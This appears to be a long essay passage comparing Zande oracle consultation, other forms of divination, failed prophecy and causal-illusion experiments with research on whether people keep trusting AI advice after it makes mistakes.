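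Still, the cases suggest two reasonable demands. An excuse should have evidence apart from the failure it explains, and it should lead to new predictions that succeed. The first demand matters even when the excuse is only that somebody made a mistake. In the 1920s Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen, a sign of charged particles, in experiments where Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none. Gershman recounts that James Chadwick, on Rutherford's side, found separate evidence that Pettersson's assistants were unreliable by showing that they reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been there.

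These demands also fit the Bayesian calculation. Gershman says that an excuse made up for the occasion is just an assumption that was improbable beforehand but fits the failure very well. Independent evidence makes that assumption more probable for a reason other than the failure. The believer had no way to observe whether a witch had disturbed the session, but if he could have learned that none had, his trust after one error should have fallen to 28% rather than 80%.

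### The Zande excuses

Some of the Azande's eight excuses meet these demands much better than others.

| Excuse | Possible evidence apart from the failure | What else should happen if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Over-use | How many sessions the packet has served | Poison kills fewer fowls the more often people use it |
| Wrong variety of plant | The plant it came from | Other poison from the same plant also kills every fowl |
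| Broken taboo | What the people who handled it ate and did | Poison that stricter men handle makes fewer mistakes |
| Witchcraft | Nothing except other oracles | Contradictions keep recurring on the questions that concern the witch |

Over-use was a good excuse because it could be checked. The owner knew how often he had used a packet before it failed, and he could have counted the dead birds from one session to the next. But this excuse explains a fowl's survival by the strength of the poison, and that explanation works just as well if the poison could not answer questions. The same is true of the excuse that the wrong variety of plant was used. Careful investigation of these two excuses would have made *benge* look more like an ordinary poison.

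Like the proposed planet Vulcan, the excuse about taboos could be tested. Two operators could have used the same packet of poison after only one of them had broken the taboo by eating elephant. If the birds died by chance, both men would have got about the same number of contradictions, and the excuse would have failed. But no Zande is known to have tried this.

Witchcraft was the weakest excuse, although it was the usual explanation for a wrong verdict. An autopsy might convince people that a man had been a witch, but it could not show that he had interfered with a particular session. Azande thought that a witch disturbed only questions that concerned him. If so, a question that had already produced a contradiction should have been more likely than a new question to produce one. If the birds died by chance, both kinds of question would have produced contradictions about half the time. After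 a contradiction, the men often repeated the question on another day, so they had the results needed to test this, but they did not count them.

The Azande sometimes asked the suspect packet whether witchcraft was troubling it. In the invented case, the answer hardly helps the believer judge whether the oracle works, because a disturbed oracle and a useless one are equally likely to answer yes. If the disturbance lasts through both questions, a yes raises his confidence that witchcraft is the cause from 74% to 79%, while his trust in the oracle slips from 80% to 79%.

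### Did Azande think in probabilities?

The numbers in the example are invented, and Azande did not talk about being 95% sure of the oracle. Evans-Pritchard found nobody who thought the oracle was nonsense, but we can infer little from that about how confident people were. Somebody who was 95% sure would have given him the same excuses as somebody who was certain. The difference matters because, under Bayes' rule, no failure can reduce the confidence of somebody who is certain.

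Gershman says people almost certainly do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. In experiments, they take account of both their earlier beliefs and the new evidence, but often give too much weight to one or the other. Critics complain that a Bayesian can make almost any behaviour look rational by choosing convenient starting beliefs, much as a believer can invent excuses for the oracle. Gershman replies that the rule makes only one prediction, which can be wrong, if researchers measure someone's starting beliefs separately, but nobody did this among the Azande.

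Hong thinks that human minds at least approximate Bayes' rule, and that failures can weaken a belief without the believer noticing. He suggests looking for signs of this, such as hesitation or a reluctance to spend as much on a ritual. He cites Coppock's persuasion experiments, in which people who met unwelcome information usually changed their minds slightly. These experiments are reasonable evidence about people in general, but they do not show that Azande who blamed witches also lost a little faith in the oracle.

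Wishful thinking is another possible explanation, since Azande were quicker to find fault with verdicts that went against them. The calculation does not include whether an error is convenient. Some of this doubt may have been sensible, because an innocent man accused of adultery knew that the verdict was wrong. It is harder to defend a man who doubted bad news about his crops but accepted good news from the same packet of poison.

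The calculation is more useful as a standard for judging beliefs than as a description of how people think, so it applies even to someone who has never heard of probability. A person who believes in the oracle and in witches can reasonably excuse one failure. But if he excuses every failure separately, he ends up more confident in the oracle than his own beliefs justify.

To judge real people by this standard, researchers need to know what those people expected beforehand. *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers*, published in 2025, reports that belief rose more after successful prayers than it fell after failed ones, if it fell at all. A larger rise than fall can be reasonable if people expected most prayers to fail, though it looks biased beside the oracle example, where an error lowers trust by 15 percentage points and a right answer raises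 it by only two. Suppose someone is 50% sure that prayer works, and expects 30% of prayers to be answered if it does and 10% if it doesn't. An answered prayer should then raise her belief to 75%, while an unanswered one should lower it only to 44%. This reasoning would not excuse someone who expected most prayers to succeed.

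## Do people elsewhere make sense of random or failed answers?

Almost all the evidence on how Azande handled wrong answers comes from one observer, who could not run controlled experiments. His account leaves open whether Azande needed beliefs like witchcraft to keep trusting *benge*, or whether anyone might treat random answers in much the same way. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel describes a relevant experiment in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)* (Garfinkel 2019). He wrote the paper for a congress in 1959, but the full text did not come out until 2019.

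### Random answers from a counsellor

Garfinkel recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that a psychiatry department was looking for new ways to advise people about personal problems. Each student described a problem to a supposed trainee counsellor, then asked him at least ten yes-or-no questions. The counsellor answered over an intercom from the next room. After each answer, the students unplugged the line and recorded their thoughts on tape. They did not know that Garfinkel had fixed the answers beforehand from a table of random numbers, with about as many yeses as noes. Students who asked the same number of questions got the same series of answers.

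He printed two sessions in full, and both begin with the same nine answers: no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no. One student, who was Jewish, took them as advice about whether to keep dating a non-Jewish girl, and the other as advice about whether to give up physics.

The counsellor told the first student to stop dating the girl, then told him to keep dating her even if his father only pretended to approve. The student had expected a no to the later question, and decided that the counsellor did not know his father well enough. He also asked whether he and the girl, if they married, should tell their children about their difference in religion or let them think the family had always had one faith. The counsellor answered no, which makes little sense as a reply to a choice between two options, but the student more or less agreed and explained that the children ought to know. At the end he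 said that he would probably have given most of the same answers himself.

The physics student had a harder time. The counsellor told him that he could improve his study habits and get his degree, then a few questions later that he could do neither. "What should I do?" the student asked. "Are you still there?" The counsellor then advised him to leave university and said he would get a commission in the Air Force but never a degree in anything. In his summing-up, the student did not complain that the advice was inconsistent. He said that he wanted to be an inventor, which did not require a degree, and that he should apparently quit and take the commission, though he could not see how he would get it.

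All ten students got through the questions without difficulty. When answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind or did not know enough about the problem, or that they had worded the question badly. Azande made similar suggestions when the poison gave contradictory answers about where Bamina should live, for example that the oracle was tired. People can make such excuses without believing in witchcraft.

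Some students wondered whether there was a trick, but fewer did anything to find out. Their suspicions faded when the answers made sense, especially if the advice matched what the student already wanted to do. Even suspicious students struggled to imagine that the answers had nothing to do with their questions. They thought the counsellor was deceiving them, much as Azande looked for a witch behind a contradictory test. When Garfinkel told the students the truth, they were surprised at how much of the advice they had supplied themselves.

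Garfinkel called this way of thinking the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. People treat each event as evidence of an underlying pattern and use the pattern to decide what the event means. The students assumed the counsellor was giving them advice, so they looked for advice in whatever he said.

He described the experiment as a demonstration, and it cannot show much more than that. He did not count how many students responded in each way, and he had no comparison group that received real advice. The students also had good reason to trust a counsellor who seemed to have been provided by a psychiatry department. Most of the answers were recommendations or forecasts, which nothing in the session could prove wrong. Still, the students turned random answers into advice in one sitting, without a tradition of divination to help them.

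### Asking a spider

In *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers*, Zeitlyn calls Garfinkel's study the most important contribution to research on divination since Evans-Pritchard's book, although Garfinkel never mentions divination. Zeitlyn used Garfinkel's study to explain what he had seen among the Mambila, who live on the border between Nigeria and Cameroon. He did his fieldwork in Somié, a Cameroonian village of about a thousand people where most married men knew how to divine.

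A Mambila diviner puts an upturned pot over the burrow of a large spider, with a stick and a stone inside and a set of marked leaves over the hole. He asks a question with two possible answers, one for the stick and one for the stone, and taps the pot. The spider comes out and disturbs the leaves, and the diviner reads the answer from where they lie. He has to wait about twenty minutes, so he often works with several spiders at once, which also lets him check an answer by putting the same question to two of them.

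In January 1987 Zeitlyn recorded a six-hour session about a little girl with malaria. Her father, Wong, had gone to a respected elder named Bi to make sure he interpreted the answers correctly. The men asked 42 questions, mainly about whether witchcraft had caused the illness and whether an oath called *sua* would protect the child. People who take this oath swear not to cause illness, and the oath threatens death to anyone else who does. The men reached a contradiction late in the session.

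| Question | What the men asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Will the oath end the problem? | No (but they did not look until they had asked question 37) |
| 34 | Is the oath the right treatment, or is it something else? | The oath |
| 35 | Will the oath end the problem? | No |
| 36 | Is the witch a man or a woman? | A woman |
| 37 | Will the oath end it, or is there other witchcraft, such as something buried? | The oath |
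| 38 | Is there something buried, or will the oath end it? | The oath |

After question 35 the men had one answer in favour of the oath and one against. They supposed they had not yet dealt with all the witchcraft, and asked about the witch. The answer reminded them of a long quarrel between Wong's wife and a female relative of his over the use of a field. People commonly took the oath in such quarrels, so it now seemed suitable again. When the men found another answer against the oath under the first pot, they asked once more about buried witchcraft, ruled it out and settled on the oath, ignoring the contradictory answers from then on.

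Zeitlyn argues that the diviners treated a contradiction as a rejection of their question. People also reject questions in ordinary conversation. If someone suggests going to the pub and his friend asks whether he has looked in his diary, the friend has given him something else to think about first instead of answering yes or no. Zeitlyn finds the same response in Garfinkel's physics student. The advice not to change his subject made no sense if he was not going to get a degree anyway, so the student dropped the yes-or-no format and asked what he should do.

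This explains the order of the diviners' questions well, but it would do so even if the answers contained no information. Of the five answers about the oath, three were for it and two against. Five tosses of a coin would split three to two, one way or the other, about five times in eight.

Zeitlyn considers a more cynical explanation, that the oath was the usual remedy and the men kept asking until they got it, but rejects it because it ignores how carefully they reasoned. But people can reason carefully and still examine unwelcome answers more closely than welcome ones. Here the men went on asking after reading two answers in a row as against the oath, but settled on it after two in a row in its favour. This was one session, and only records of many could show whether diviners asked further questions more often when an answer went against the expected remedy.

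The Zande rule for a double test was stricter. If the two answers contradicted each other, the question had to wait for another day, which left the questioner with a failure to explain. A Mambila diviner could put a new question to the spider straight away, which took twenty minutes, and the contradiction became part of the inquiry. Mambila therefore probably had fewer failures to excuse, which may be one reason why Zeitlyn never heard any of them express doubts about divination. But Azande did not always follow their rule. When the oracle gave contradictory answers about Bamina, they asked who was threatening him, much as Mambila would have done.

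A system with more possible answers gives a diviner other ways to avoid an awkward one. Werbner (1973), in *The Superabundance of Understanding*, describes how the Kalanga of Botswana threw four two-sided pieces of ivory, which could fall in sixteen combinations. Each combination had at least one name, such as Endurance or Fatigue, and a meaning that the diviner and his clients had to work out together. When a troubling combination came up at one session, the diviner played it down by pointing out that several related combinations that would have confirmed it had not. People seldom threw the pieces more than seven times in a session, so at least nine of the sixteen combinations would usually be missing.

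### The flood that did not come

A prediction with a date leaves less room for interpretation than a contradiction does. Yet Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter thought they had seen people believe in a prediction more strongly after it failed. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) is about Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings in outer space sent her messages. According to these messages, a great flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers just before it. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to be believers.

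No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The psychologists wrote that believers who had avoided journalists now contacted the newspapers themselves and tried harder to win converts. They explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the evidence. Believers who had given up a great deal for the prophecy could ease this discomfort by persuading others that it was true. On this theory, a failure can strengthen a belief, whereas secondary elaborations only leave it intact.

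In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's papers, some newly unsealed, and with 1950s UFO magazines. He concluded that the book's main claims were false and that its authors knew this.

The group had been looking for converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's most important followers, had sent a warning about the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin spent more than an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and they did not treat this as a serious attempt to convert anyone. When she did the same with an Air Force sergeant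 on 18 December, they used the visit to illustrate how hard the group was working to win converts.

The psychologists also influenced what they were supposed to observe. They and their assistants made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, and Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to appear, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied at length that he had sacrificed a great deal and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up at once and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

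This is damaging because the speech and the message are two of the best-known signs of the believers' persistence, and both came after a researcher's prompting. Even without the prompting, a single case with no comparison group could not have shown that cognitive dissonance caused the persistence.

The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on to teach for decades as Sister Thedra, but Kelly checked 24 volumes of her teachings and found no defense of the prophecy or the message that replaced it. Later studies of other groups also count against the idea that failure leads to more recruiting. Research on Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, found that they won fewer converts after failed predictions.

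Kelly's case is strong on the recruiting and the interference, but weaker on how completely the belief disappeared. He acknowledges that the group kept the belief for at least a few days, and he found no record of Laughead or his wife formally retracting it. In 1955 Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, which changed the prophecy's meaning so that it could still be true. The couple's later silence shows that they had stopped promoting the prophecy, but not necessarily that they thought it had been false.

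Martin and the Laugheads also kept believing in messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs had even deepened, and that Kelly should have paid more attention to this. He also doubted that the book's flaws did much damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance. In his paper, Kelly answers the point about UFOs by applying the psychologists' own standard. They used the expectation of William Miller's followers that Christ would return in 1844 as an example of a disproved belief, but they did not expect those followers to give up Christianity. By that standard, only faith in Martin's particular prophecy would count.

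Kelly is right about what the book set out to prove. But its main characters, Martin and the Laugheads, stopped defending one prophecy while keeping faith in its source, much as Azande threw away a bad packet of poison and kept the oracle. The fate of the wider group also fits Evans-Pritchard's account, since the prophecy was of a visible event on a fixed date, a kind of prediction that Azande did not ask the oracle to make.

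It is hard to say how often groups survive such failures, because those that collapse leave fewer traces. Kelly re-examined five groups that a 1985 review had cited as examples of survival. Two had fallen apart immediately, another had lost many members, and nobody could establish what had happened to a fourth.

### Crediting a useless drug

Psychologists can avoid some of these problems by inventing both the remedy and the patients. In the usual experiment, people read about a series of imaginary patients, one at a time. They learn whether each patient took a certain drug and whether he recovered, and at the end they rate how well the drug works from 0 to 100. Helena Matute and other researchers have studied what they call causal illusions in this way. The correct answer depends on a simple subtraction:

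benefit of the drug = (share of treated patients who recover) − (share of untreated patients who recover)

García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2024), in *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, give the figures from one such experiment.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 27 | 9 |
| Did not take it | 9 | 3 |

Three-quarters of the patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so it made no difference. But only 3% of the participants rated it 0, and 87% rated it 50 or more. The illusion that a drug works tends to be stronger when most patients recover and most take the drug, because people then see many patients who took it and got better. People likewise saw many of the oracle's reassurances about marriages and building sites followed by good outcomes, which made the oracle seem reliable.

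Some psychologists doubt that this is an illusion. Peter Lovibond and colleagues pointed out that participants seldom learn why some patients got the drug and others did not. If doctors gave it only to the sickest, an equal recovery rate would mean that it worked. Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated conditions*, tested this objection on 260 people. Half saw a coin toss decide whether each patient got the drug, while the others received no explanation. Again 75% of patients recovered with or without it. The average rating was 55 among those who saw the coin toss and 53 among the rest, a difference easily explained by chance. In a second experiment, the researchers also explained why random assignment matters and excluded anyone who had not understood, and they got the same result.

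Lovibond's objection therefore does not explain most of the effect. But people may be less mistaken than their ratings suggest. There were only 24 patients in each group, too few to rule out a real difference of up to about 25 percentage points. Someone who allowed for this could sensibly have rated the drug a little above 0, though hardly at 53. Most participants also knew that patients could recover on their own. When Barreiro and colleagues asked why the treated patients had recovered, 58% credited both the drug and whatever had cured the untreated ones, and only 16% credited the drug alone.

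More evidence does not necessarily correct the mistake. In an experiment that García-Arch and colleagues reanalysed, people saw 288 patients in six blocks of 48 and rated the drug after every block. About 59% kept roughly the same opinion throughout, while 41% gradually lowered their ratings. García-Arch and colleagues found a similar division in a new experiment and again in a representative British sample. The division may be less sharp in reality, because their method is designed to sort people into groups. Other participants, who rated the drug only once, after seeing all 288 patients, gave it about the same ratings as those who rated it after every block had given after their first 48.

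So the repeated questions seem to have helped more than the extra patients. After each block, participants had to estimate how many people would recover with and without the drug, which probably made them think about the untreated patients. Nobody regularly asked Azande what happened to men who ignored the oracle's warnings.

Because the experimenters decide who recovers, they know that the drug is useless and can change one condition at a time, which nobody could do with Dorothy Martin's followers or the Azande. But the participants have nothing to lose by being wrong about an imaginary drug, and no neighbours who already trust it. They also form their opinion in one sitting, which is very different from holding a belief since childhood. People with stronger illusions in these experiments also tend to hold more superstitious and paranormal beliefs. This correlation is the best link between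 the experiments and such beliefs, but it does not show that being prone to the illusions produced them.

In another version of the task, participants choose which patients to treat. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* used this version with high-school students, who each saw 40 patients. People normally give the drug to most of them. If someone treated 36 patients and three-quarters of those recovered, he would see 27 successes and have only four untreated patients to compare them with. In the British sample, the people who had gradually corrected their opinion of the drug also gave it less often when they could choose, so they saw more of what happened without it.

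## Do people keep trusting AI after it makes mistakes?

Azande kept consulting *benge* although it contradicted itself in about half of all double tests. Some experiments suggest that people are much less forgiving of computers. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked nearly 2,400 people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

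### When people saw the mistakes

In the first of the five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates, using facts such as test scores and work experience. Some people first made 15 practice forecasts, some watched the model make them, some did both and some did neither. Those who practised or watched saw the correct answer after each forecast. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts for ten more students or on their own.

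The model's forecasts were clearly more accurate than the human forecasts, with a correlation of 0.53 with the real results compared with 0.16. But people who had watched only the model make forecasts rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, while those who had seen no forecasts rated it at 3.04. People who had made only their own practice forecasts did not become significantly less confident in themselves, although their mistakes were larger.

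They had some reason for their low opinion of the model. A forecast earned a bonus only if it fell within five percentile points of the right answer. Judging from the payments, the model did this about 18% of the time, against 14% for the humans, so anyone who watched it saw it miss repeatedly. This explanation works less well for a later task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. The model's average error there was about four places, roughly half the human error, and people still became less willing to use it after seeing its results.

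Unlike a Zande, these participants learned the right answer at once, had no earlier faith in the model, and could always use their own judgement instead. A Zande who wanted to know which neighbour was bewitching him could only have consulted another oracle.

Later work found that people do not always stop using a computer after it makes mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argued that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's, and cited a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people kept this preference after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can always make such changes, since they can reword the question or edit the answer.

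In more recent experiments, one of them with a language model, blatant mistakes put people off more than equally wrong ones that were harder to spot. People avoided another person in much the same way after that person made a blatant mistake.

Two large reviews suggest that there is no general rule. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, which depended strongly on the context. If you compared one person's reaction to AI with another's reaction to a human, the reaction to the human would be more favorable only about 56% of the time. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covered more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan, it found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not need to be tailored to the individual, as in forecasting a product's sales, and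 avoided it when they thought it less capable. Most of this research is about whether people choose AI rather than whether they notice when it is wrong.

### When nobody pointed them out

A chatbot usually explains its answer fluently, and often nobody tells the user whether the answer was right. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

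In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, while the rest could consult ChatGPT on the screen if they wanted. Shaw and Nave had given the chatbot hidden instructions, so for each puzzle it randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

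The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but that figure counts only the times they consulted the chatbot. They consulted it on 53% of the puzzles for which it would give a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. They would have got many of those wrong anyway, since people working alone were right only 46% of the time.

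Comparing the groups gives a better measure of the harm. People with access to the chatbot got 71% of the puzzles right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they scored about 14 percentage points lower than people who worked alone. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of thinking for themselves.

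Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Those who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, but they reported their trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected what they said.

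These mistakes were hard to notice, although a minute's arithmetic would have exposed them. If the ball costs ten cents, the total is $1.20. But most people would have come up with ten cents themselves, so they had no reason to do the arithmetic unless something seemed wrong.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave made the mistakes visible to half of the 450 participants by telling them after each puzzle whether they had been right. They also paid this half extra for correct answers. The other half got neither. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

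| | No extra pay or feedback | Extra pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot's wrong answers, when they consulted it | 80% | 58% |
| Followed its right answers, when they consulted it | 88% | 92% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 69% | 81% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |

People who received pay and feedback rejected the machine's wrong answers more than twice as often as the other group, and followed its right answers slightly more often. Unlike the participants in the 2015 experiments, they did not turn against the machine in general. One likely reason is that they could decide whether to follow it on each puzzle, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues usually made people commit to one forecaster for ten rounds.

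But the last row of the table shows that people with pay and feedback also did much better without the chatbot, which makes the improvement less impressive. Compared with working alone, getting a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, against 12 for the other group. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that feedback made a wrong answer less harmful. We also can't tell from this experiment whether the pay or the feedback mattered, because the same people got both.

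In the experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received AI advice were less likely to say that they didn't know, even when they had a financial reason to be accurate. The AI was almost always wrong on the questions used, and nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as large with an AI that is usually right. The Azande's double test was more cautious in this respect, because a contradiction left the question open.

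Together, the experiments suggest that people can quickly lose trust in a machine when somebody shows them its mistakes, and that they often follow it when they haven't noticed that it is wrong. The first finding is less certain than it seems, because the studies used different machines, tasks and choices.

### Believing a prediction with nothing behind it

The chatbot gave wrong answers to puzzles that had right ones, whereas *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) describes an experiment with made-up predictions. The researchers gave 238 people predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly based on AI, astrology or a personality test, and asked how believable each was.

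People who found the astrological predictions more believable also tended to believe the AI ones. After adjusting for age, education, gullibility, belief in the paranormal and attitudes to AI, among other things, the researchers found that each extra point of belief in the astrological predictions went with about 0.31 extra points of belief in the AI predictions. For the personality predictions, the figure was 0.46. They concluded that people treat AI predictions less rationally than popular accounts suggest.

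A more mundane explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything. The same participants rated all three sources, and adjusting for gullibility scores from a questionnaire would remove only part of this tendency. Believing a prediction is also different from acting on it. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, from the American Marketing Association, makes this distinction between bystanders and decision-makers.

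More importantly for the comparison with *benge*, the experiment measured whether people believed the predictions, not how they responded after one failed. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) is a longer account of the same experiment, not a replication. A useful follow-up would let people see some of the predictions fail, then ask whether they had lost more faith in the astrologer or the AI.

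People may also trust an AI more if they think it knows things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study in which people who credited an AI with knowledge or intelligence relied on it more, though the study could not show that one caused the other. But people can also trust something they don't think is a person, as the Azande trusted *benge*.

### Blaming the prompt

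People who get a bad answer from a chatbot can say they worded the question badly, used an old version, or chose the wrong setting. Each excuse explains the failure and leaves their trust in AI intact, so these excuses look very much like secondary elaborations. In 1959, Garfinkel's students likewise blamed their own wording for the counsellor's random answers.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people excuse AI in this way, or whether those who do so trust it more afterwards. Dietvorst and colleagues may already have some evidence, because they asked many of their participants to explain in their own words why they had chosen the model or the human. Somebody could search those answers for excuses.

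*Algorithm Correction Appreciation* (Sun, 2020) describes an experiment that comes closer. People turned away from an algorithm after seeing it err, as in the earlier studies, but their trust recovered when both they and the algorithm could learn from their errors. They seem to have trusted the algorithm's ability to correct itself more than their own. This suggests that "the new version will have fixed that" could be an effective excuse, but Sun did not study excuses that people made up themselves.

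Ordinary surveys may not show whether people keep trusting AI after it makes mistakes. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) followed software students who worked on projects with AI. Almost all of them said in surveys that AI had helped them reach their goals or save time. The fixed questions did not reveal who had surrendered their judgement to it, but the students described that experience in focus groups. People might similarly agree on a questionnaire that AI makes mistakes, then find a reason to excuse each one they meet.

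Unlike witchcraft, the causes that AI users blame are real. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who blamed hidden instructions for the chatbot's wrong answers would have been right. As with the Zande excuses, the test is whether there is any evidence for the excuse apart from the failure.

| Excuse | What would make it true | Evidence apart from the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Badly worded question | The same model does better with clearer wording | Its results with both wordings on many questions, including ones it first got right |
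| Old version | The newer model makes fewer mistakes of this kind | Both versions' results on the same questions |
| Wrong setting | The model lacked something it needed, such as access to a document | Its results with and without the document |

The excuse that a question was badly worded is the easiest to abuse. Someone who rewords his question until he gets an answer he likes will end up blaming his earlier wordings and thinking highly of the AI, whether or not the last answer was correct. To use the excuse fairly, he would have to be just as willing to reword a question after an answer he likes.

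Blaming an AI's mistake on the old version is like blaming the oracle's failure on a bad packet of poison and throwing it away. But a new packet was no better at finding witches, whereas newer AI models usually are better than older ones. If the old version was unreliable, the user also has less reason to trust everything else it told him, including advice he has already followed. And if he switches versions every few months and disregards earlier mistakes each time, he may never see enough mistakes from any one version to stop trusting it.

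Even when the excuse for a mistake is true, it gives users no more reason to rely on the next answer unless they can tell when the problem has gone. Someone who knew that hidden instructions were spoiling half of the chatbot's answers, but not which half, would have had to solve every puzzle themselves.

### Advice that events rarely test

Some AI mistakes are obvious, as when a program crashes or a traveller finds that there is no 9.40 train. But when people ask whether to leave a job or end a relationship, they see the outcome of only the option they choose. Someone who stays in a job on a chatbot's advice will never know how leaving would have turned out, just as the Zande who built elsewhere never learned whether the oracle's warning had been right.

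Personal questions may also have no agreed right answer. Whether someone should move to another city depends partly on what he wants, and that may change after he moves. If he is happy there, the advice was good, but if he isn't, he can still decide that the move taught him something.

The Next Web describes an app called Moot, in which five AI personas debate a user's life choices and then vote. If all five run on the same model, they will probably share many of its mistakes, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate advisers, though it may feel the same. A prince's oracle could give the same kind of false support when it agreed with a family's own oracle.

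Senior politicians ask such questions too. In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary. He had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience. ChatGPT listed possible reasons, including a lack of government support, and suggested some science programmes.

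These were modest requests, and his department said that such tools did not replace advice from officials. The records of his questions don't show how much weight he gave the answers. Still, he could hardly have learned from later events that either answer was wrong. Many things affect how fast businesses adopt AI, so adoption might speed up even after a policy based on the wrong explanation. He could have found out how many people listened to a podcast he went on, but not how many he would have reached on a different one.

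A minister's human advisers face the same problem, because nobody sees the result of the policy he rejected. Their advice about why businesses are slow to adopt AI may be no better tested than a chatbot's. The problem comes from the question, so even an excellent AI would face it.

### How good is the adviser?

Unlike *benge*, which was probably no more accurate than a coin toss, AI is often more accurate than the experts it advises. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). It decides what to ask about the patient, chooses tests, and revises its diagnosis after each result.

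EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

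A doctor in that position should usually defer to the system. It was wrong in 17% of the complex cases, so a typical doctor could have been right where it was wrong in at most 17% of cases. Even then, the system would have been right where the doctor was wrong in 64%. When only one of them had the correct diagnosis, it was therefore the system nearly four times out of five, or more often if they tended to fail on the same cases. A doctor who overruled the system at every disagreement would have made more wrong diagnoses than one who always deferred.

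The comparison used simulated cases and individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and it did not test whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study with a hospital in Boston. Deferring to AI may also do harm that a single test cannot show. Shaw and Nave mention studies of AI-assisted endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly relied on AI became worse at diagnosis without it.

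Their own experiment shows that even careless deference can pay. In the first study, the chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it got an average of 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for people working alone. If *q* is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, and people go on using it in the same way, their accuracy is

71.0% × *q* + 31.5% × (1 − *q*).

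This equals the 45.8% people scored alone when *q* is about 36%. Above that, they would do better with the chatbot than without it, even though they followed most of its mistakes. In the third experiment, this advantage disappeared for people given pay and feedback, who averaged 63% with the chatbot and 64% alone, because they had become much better at the puzzles themselves. How much it is reasonable to defer to an adviser depends on both the adviser's accuracy and one's own.

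AI's accuracy also makes its failures easier to accept honestly. Azande looked for something to blame when the oracle failed. A doctor who sees MAI-DxO miss one difficult diagnosis in six can accept the misses as ordinary mistakes, because that is about the rate she would expect from its record. She doesn't need to blame the prompt, and she can keep most of her trust in the system.

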